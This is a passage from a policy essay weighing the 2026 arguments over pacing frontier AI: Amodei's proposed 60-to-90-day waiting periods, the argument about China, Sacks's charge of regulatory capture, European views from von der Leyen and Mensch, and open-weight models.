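The wait would last 60 to 90 days. Amodei still considered a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that, on the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Developers would have to prove their safeguards worked before crossing each threshold.

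Some employees want to go further than their leaders. VandeHei and Allen write that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic think the companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones altogether.

### The argument about China

Three days after Amodei's September essay, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives rejected a pause and warned that the country could lose its edge to China, Al Jazeera reported. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026), which cites that story, adds that other American officials and some technology executives said a slowdown could help China.

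But Amodei hadn't proposed a pause. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks such confusion is inevitable while nobody has defined pacing, because opponents can accuse its supporters of wanting things they don't want. Leicht describes pacing as choosing the speed of progress to suit the available safeguards. A pause, in Leicht's view, would probably be a blunder, because development might resume later in worse conditions.

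The waiting period is specific enough to estimate how much it would shrink the American lead. METR, which now assesses Anthropic's models and safety practices, found in November that the models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). If a developer lost all of that help while it waited, it would work at about half speed, so a 90-day wait would delay progress by about 45 days. The last column of the table assumes a new frontier model every six months.

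| Waiting period | Most progress lost per model | Most progress lost in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 7 days | 4 weeks |
| 60 days | 30 days | 4 months |
| 90 days | 45 days | 6 months |

The losses would probably be much smaller, because developers could keep using their older models during the wait. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China. Even the longest wait would take about two years to use up a six-month lead, and only if Chinese developers didn't slow down at all. The Speaker's warning is more convincing against a pause, since a year-long pause by American developers alone could use up the whole lead. It may also apply to Amodei's capability thresholds, which could block a model for much longer than 90 days.

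Amodei also worries about China, and wants to keep American export controls on advanced chips while the two governments discuss safety. Both sides of the slowdown debate therefore want to protect the American lead, but they disagree about how much they can use it to improve safety.

There is little evidence of what China's government thinks of the proposals. In a footnote, Amodei praises the White House for steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would help both countries after an accident, but it wouldn't require either to slow down. China's investment in its own chips suggests it wants to keep catching up, as the formal models would predict, though it would want domestic chips even under a slowdown.

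The US government was also slow to act. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes political intransigence in response to the September appeal. The developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but there were still no new laws by early December, according to VandeHei and Allen. That could change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, as Parekh notes in a second post.

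### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, has been the most persistent American critic of the proposals. He told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and that safety was up to the developers (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He also suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose departure had drawn new attention to the issue (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026).

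Sacks also had two more serious arguments. One is that developers don't need Washington's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) puts it in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. This is true of each company individually, and Anthropic has partly slowed down. It postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and adopted a 14-day waiting period, far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors, which is the reason Amodei gives for wanting a law. Companies may also need the government's help to slow down together. Amodei calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging", presumably because competitors who agree to limit their products may break antitrust law.

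The other argument is that the plan is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit its established companies. Sacks wrote that audits and evaluations are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but that the plan would fail for the many "small custom models" that companies now use. Much private AI is made up of such models, so the objection matters to many firms outside the AI industry.

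Fixed costs do favour large companies. If complying with the law cost $20 million a year, that would add 7 per cent to the cost of a $300 million training run but more than double the cost of South Korea's best model, which used about $15 million of computing power.

However, Amodei's outline applies only to companies at or near the frontier. DoorDash's product-matching model and a hospital's fine-tuned copy of Llama would be exempt. Congress could write the law more broadly, which would make Sacks's objection much stronger. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

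The accusation about motives is harder to test. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic can afford to lose its place in an oligopoly only if its revenue keeps growing at an extraordinary rate. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote the first essay. But Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and objects to letting the industry police itself. Someone who distrusts Anthropic can therefore want stricter regulation than Amodei does.

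Anthropic's conduct since September gives some support to both views. It has moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models to safety and security, is moving over 100 more, and has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Those are real sacrifices for a company that had just gone public. But a leader loses less from slowing down if its rivals must slow down too. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent on the morning of the November announcement, so investors probably didn't expect the plan to ruin the company, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

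### Von der Leyen and Mensch

The European Union wants more independence in technology but has no developer at the frontier. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament on 16 September that "we do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology". She argued that Europe could still get the greatest value from it by using AI in factories, hospitals, farming and self-driving vehicles. A year earlier the Commission had described European AI as "essential to Europe's future independence", and Soares and Jahangir call the change a major shift.

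In the same speech, von der Leyen called on Europe to "pace the frontier". She reasoned that since the heads of the most advanced companies had said it was time to slow down self-improving models, Europe should be equally clear. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* that the Commission would invite the leading developers to discuss how public authorities could help. It would also work with Canada, Britain and other partners on testing models, verification and early warnings.

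European critics mostly objected to the details. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked that Amodei's rhetoric was "copied almost wholesale". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the directness but said clear red lines and a plan for systems that can't be shown to be under human control were missing. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) raised doubts about Europe's influence over companies based in America.

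Von der Leyen's position on AI fits poorly with the rest of her speech. According to the *State of the Union 2026 Address* (von der Leyen, 2026), Europe depends on China for more than 80 per cent of many critical raw materials, and a new European corporation will buy and stockpile them because "our independence and security" are at stake. But Europe can't stockpile access to closed frontier models, and the risk of losing that access was well known after the American export order of June. The Commission is trying to reduce that risk further down the supply chain, with more European data centres and a law to increase demand for sovereign clouds. Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, accepts that Europe needn't win the race but warns that expertise at the frontier accumulates. If Europe stops building models, it may gradually lose the ability to judge those built elsewhere.

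Arthur Mensch, chief executive of Mistral, answered the calls for a slowdown on 15 October with an essay called "Build or surrender". *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mensch called leaving frontier models to the United States and China "a fundamental mistake" that would lock Europe into unprecedented economic dependence. He argued that Europeans had made this mistake with the internet and now pay American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year. The owner of a closed model decides its price, its permitted uses and which versions stay available. Five days later, Mensch added that Europe would get "leftovers" if it stopped building.

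Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL, agreed that "we need our own models". He said that software companies now spend part of their budgets on AI models instead of engineers' salaries, and that without European models this money goes to the United States. The head of Legora, which makes AI for lawyers, sided with von der Leyen and saw the gains in using frontier models rather than building them.

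Everyone in this dispute has a commercial interest in it. Mistral was worth €21 billion in September, wants to raise more money and plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year. It needs investors and governments to believe that Europe should build frontier models. Legora would benefit more from cheap access to the best model, wherever it comes from. But Mensch's argument about closed models is the one economists make about hold-up, and it doesn't depend on Mistral's finances. The €260 billion figure is less persuasive because it covers all kinds of cloud services and software, and a European frontier model would replace only a small part of them.

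Mensch and Kutylowski argued about who should build frontier models, and Constantin quotes neither of them on how fast to build them. Someone can want a European frontier model and also want frontier development to slow, so their statements are not evidence that they oppose a slowdown. Mensch's interests don't show whether he opposes one either. Mistral would gain time if a law slowed only the leading developers, but it would lose if the law also covered Mistral or discouraged investors from funding its next model. Mensch was answering people who would tell European companies to stop building, but von der Leyen did not tell them to stop.

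Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Hassabis endorsed the idea on 30 November. Such a pact could include a slowdown, but a government could accept the principle without slowing its own programme.

### The defence of open weights

Apart from the developers themselves, the people most likely to feel threatened by new restrictions are those who publish or download open weights. A group of them released a letter in July, shortly before "Pacing the Frontier". They credited much of the innovation since the rise of open-source software to a long tradition of "learning from, building upon, and improving existing technologies". In a blog post on both letters, the programmer Simon Willison named Anthropic as the notable absence among the signatories and counted 1,324 names on "Pacing the Frontier" by early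 August (Willison, 2026).

Anthropic replied to the letter on open weights three days later. It said it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", but warned about misuse in cyberattacks and biological attacks, and about authoritarian governments building stronger models than the United States. It also wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

That demand would hurt followers more than the waiting period would. The waiting period applies to a company that has just advanced the frontier, so it gives everyone behind it a little time to catch up. Limits on distillation take away a cheap way to do so, and export controls restrict access to chips. A state or firm that wants its own AI could therefore support the waiting period and still object strongly to the other measures Anthropic favours.

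Supporters of open weights can also support a slowdown. OpenAI said in July that it hoped to work with "the open-source community" to develop the tools for pacing. The two aims conflict mainly when weights are published, because nobody can recall them afterwards. A pacing law would therefore have to require testing of open-weight models near the frontier before their release. The best open-weight models trail by roughly four to eight months on most tests, so whether the law covered them would depend on how Congress defined "near". Most of these models are also Chinese, and an American law could restrict their use in the United States but not their publication.

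Parekh recounts that Huang has disagreed with Amodei about China and open-source AI all year. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells chips both to the leading AI developers and to those trying to catch up, and would lose sales if governments blocked large training runs or tightened export controls. This commercial interest doesn't make Huang wrong, and Amodei's proposals also suit his own company, Anthropic.

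### Interests and stated reasons

The table sorts the main participants by what they said about a slowdown, which often differs from what they said about building AI.

| Participant | Interest | View of a slowdown | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Sells frontier models | For it, by law; against a general pause | Loss of control; keeping ahead of authoritarian states |
| Altman | Sells frontier models | For shared limits on capability | Loss of control |
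| Sacks | Adviser to the government of a producer state | Companies may slow themselves; against Amodei's law | Costs for small developers |
| House Speaker | Legislator in a producer state | Against a pause | Rivalry with China |
| Von der Leyen | Leads a dependent bloc that is building its own data centres | For it | Dangers of self-improving models |
| Mensch and Kutylowski | Sell European AI | None reported | Independence and income, as reasons to build |

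Rivalry with China was the main reason American politicians gave for refusing to slow down. Even Amodei cited authoritarian states as a reason not to pause. Europeans who cited independence as a reason to build AI didn't use it to argue against a slowdown. This fits the formal models reasonably well, since the strongest resistance came from the United States, which had a lead to lose. It fits less well with the idea that the spread of sovereign AI is already the main political obstacle to a slowdown.

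The best-known changes of mind were all towards caution. Altman went from promoting acceleration to proposing limits, Amodei decided that slowing down had become useful, and von der Leyen stopped treating a European lead as necessary. Altman and Amodei took positions that conflict with at least some of their companies' short-term interests, which makes their fears more credible, though both would prefer rules that also bind their competitors.

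Von der Leyen's support is weaker evidence of what dependent states would accept, because it required Europe to give up very little. Nearly all the models that Amodei's law would slow are American. Europe would give up more under a limit as low as the one in MIRI's draft treaty, which would also stop Mistral from training its next large model and remove much of the purpose of the planned gigafactories that the EU has already promised to pay for.
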